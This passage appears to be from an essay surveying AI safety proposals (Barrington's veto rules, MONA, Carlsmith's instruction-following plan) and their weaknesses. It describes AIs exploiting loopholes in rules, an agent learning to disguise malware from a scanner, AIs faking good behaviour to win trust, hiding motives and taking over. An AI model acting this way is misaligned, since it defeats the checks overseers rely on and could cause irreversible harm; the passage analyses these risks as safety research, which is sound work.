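The search also makes the rule's mistakes matter more. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and its rule rejects 99 of those and no others. If the AI chose at random from the remaining 9,901 plans, it would almost certainly choose a harmless one. But if harmful plans are the most effective way to reach its goal, it will choose the one the rule missed.

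Barrington acknowledges that his system would look for loopholes in its duties. For example, an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they killed themselves. He argues that the value-seeking module will learn not to propose actions that the veto module will reject. But the same training would also teach it to propose harmful actions that the veto module fails to recognise. The same problem could arise when a Scientist AI screens another agent's plans, if that agent could learn from the Scientist AI's verdicts.

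MONA handles this objection better because its learner isn't rewarded when a detour helps later. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending out malicious software, until a scanner catches it. Ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. A MONA learner would have no reason to learn this trick, even if the overseer had never thought of it, because compressing the code wouldn't seem more useful to her. But the learner also won't discover good plans that she can't understand.

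Carlsmith takes the objection seriously, and notes that it would apply even to an AI with ideal human virtues, which might look for a virtuous way to take over the world. Part of his reply is that the rules may have to block three routes instead of a hundred, because people can limit an AI's access to money, computers and other people. He thinks this is realistic for systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help make later ones safe.

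He also thinks that instructions can rule out more than a list of forbidden acts can. Sabotage or an attempt to take over the world would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions, and it might be possible simply to tell an AI to stay open to correction. People could use other instruction-following systems to look for gaps in the instructions. An AI that understood its instructions would see that pulling a string tied to the rope defeats the purpose of the rule. Whether it would also be motivated to respect that purpose depends on its training.

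Carlsmith's idea of constitutive pursuit is a further reply. If an AI seeks a result only because that counts as following instructions, and its grasp of "following instructions" fails in a strange situation, it may also stop pursuing the result. It would then be less useful, but not necessarily dangerous. A separate rule attached to an independent goal lacks this advantage, because the goal survives when the rule fails. Carlsmith concedes that small errors in a rule are dangerous when people rely on it to restrain another drive towards a result.

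One commenter on his essay doubts that training would produce this arrangement. An AI that learns to complete tasks might treat an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing its current task. The commenter expects training to make the AI's main planning process aim at results, with the rules as an outer shell. They would prefer the planning itself to aim at keeping the AI's human principal in control. But keeping the principal in control is a goal about the state of the world, so an engineer who specified it slightly wrong would face the usual dangers of a faulty outcome goal. Settling the disagreement about what training will produce would require experiments on trained systems.

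### Situations nobody can test safely

All these designs also have to work in situations that differ from their training. An imitator may have no relevant example, an approval-directed agent may misjudge what its overseer would say, and an absolutist AI may fail to recognise a killing that happens in a new way. Barrington presents absolute bans as protection against bad habits that a system learns in a simulator and carries into the real world. But if the system learned the ban in the same simulator, the ban may also fail in the real world.

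In an earlier essay, Carlsmith explains why mistakes of this kind are hard to correct. The only way to check whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take control is to give it one, and if it takes the chance, people may not get a second try. They therefore have to infer its behaviour from safer tests, which may mislead them if they can't evaluate what the AI did or if it is behaving well only to gain their trust.

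He proposes training the AI to follow instructions where it can't do serious harm, making sure it isn't faking, and studying how its behaviour carries over to new situations until people have good reason to trust it with dangerous options. Its instructions would then have to exclude rogue behaviour, and he expects writing them to be the easiest part.

In defence of this plan, Carlsmith argues that the AI's concepts don't have to match human ones exactly. Suppose an AI avoids "dischmonesty" instead of dishonesty. The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some unusual cases. The AI is still safe if they also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or if its mistakes there don't involve seeking power. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about far-fetched cases and still be trustworthy.

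Carlsmith compares rejecting rogue actions to sorting photographs. A program can identify cats in unfamiliar pictures fairly well even if it doesn't recognise them as people do. To create the most cat-like image possible, it would need a much more accurate concept of a cat, because the search would exploit every flaw in the concept. He thinks an AI that optimises the whole future is more like that search. The comparison works best for a system with no strong goal of its own. If the AI is also searching for the most effective plan that its rules will pass, it may find a bad plan that they wrongly pass, much as an altered picture can fool an image classifier. Carlsmith acknowledges that classifiers are vulnerable to such pictures.

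Developers could also make the new situations more familiar. Carlsmith suggests increasing an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, then testing it thoroughly at its new level before giving it any. Developers could then keep training it on its real work by checking a random sample of tasks, which the AI can't distinguish from the rest. A dangerous opportunity might then arise in a task much like those it had trained on.

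He concedes that this may not be enough. A more capable AI might come to understand the world in new terms, so that its old concept of lying no longer applied as before. It might hide its motives, or the move to dangerous situations might cause problems nobody has anticipated. His optimism also rests partly on how well the AI systems of late 2025 followed instructions in unfamiliar settings, and he expects the task to become harder with systems more intelligent than people. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on such systems to turn down power when nobody understands their motives, and he wants people to use earlier, weaker systems to find an alternative.
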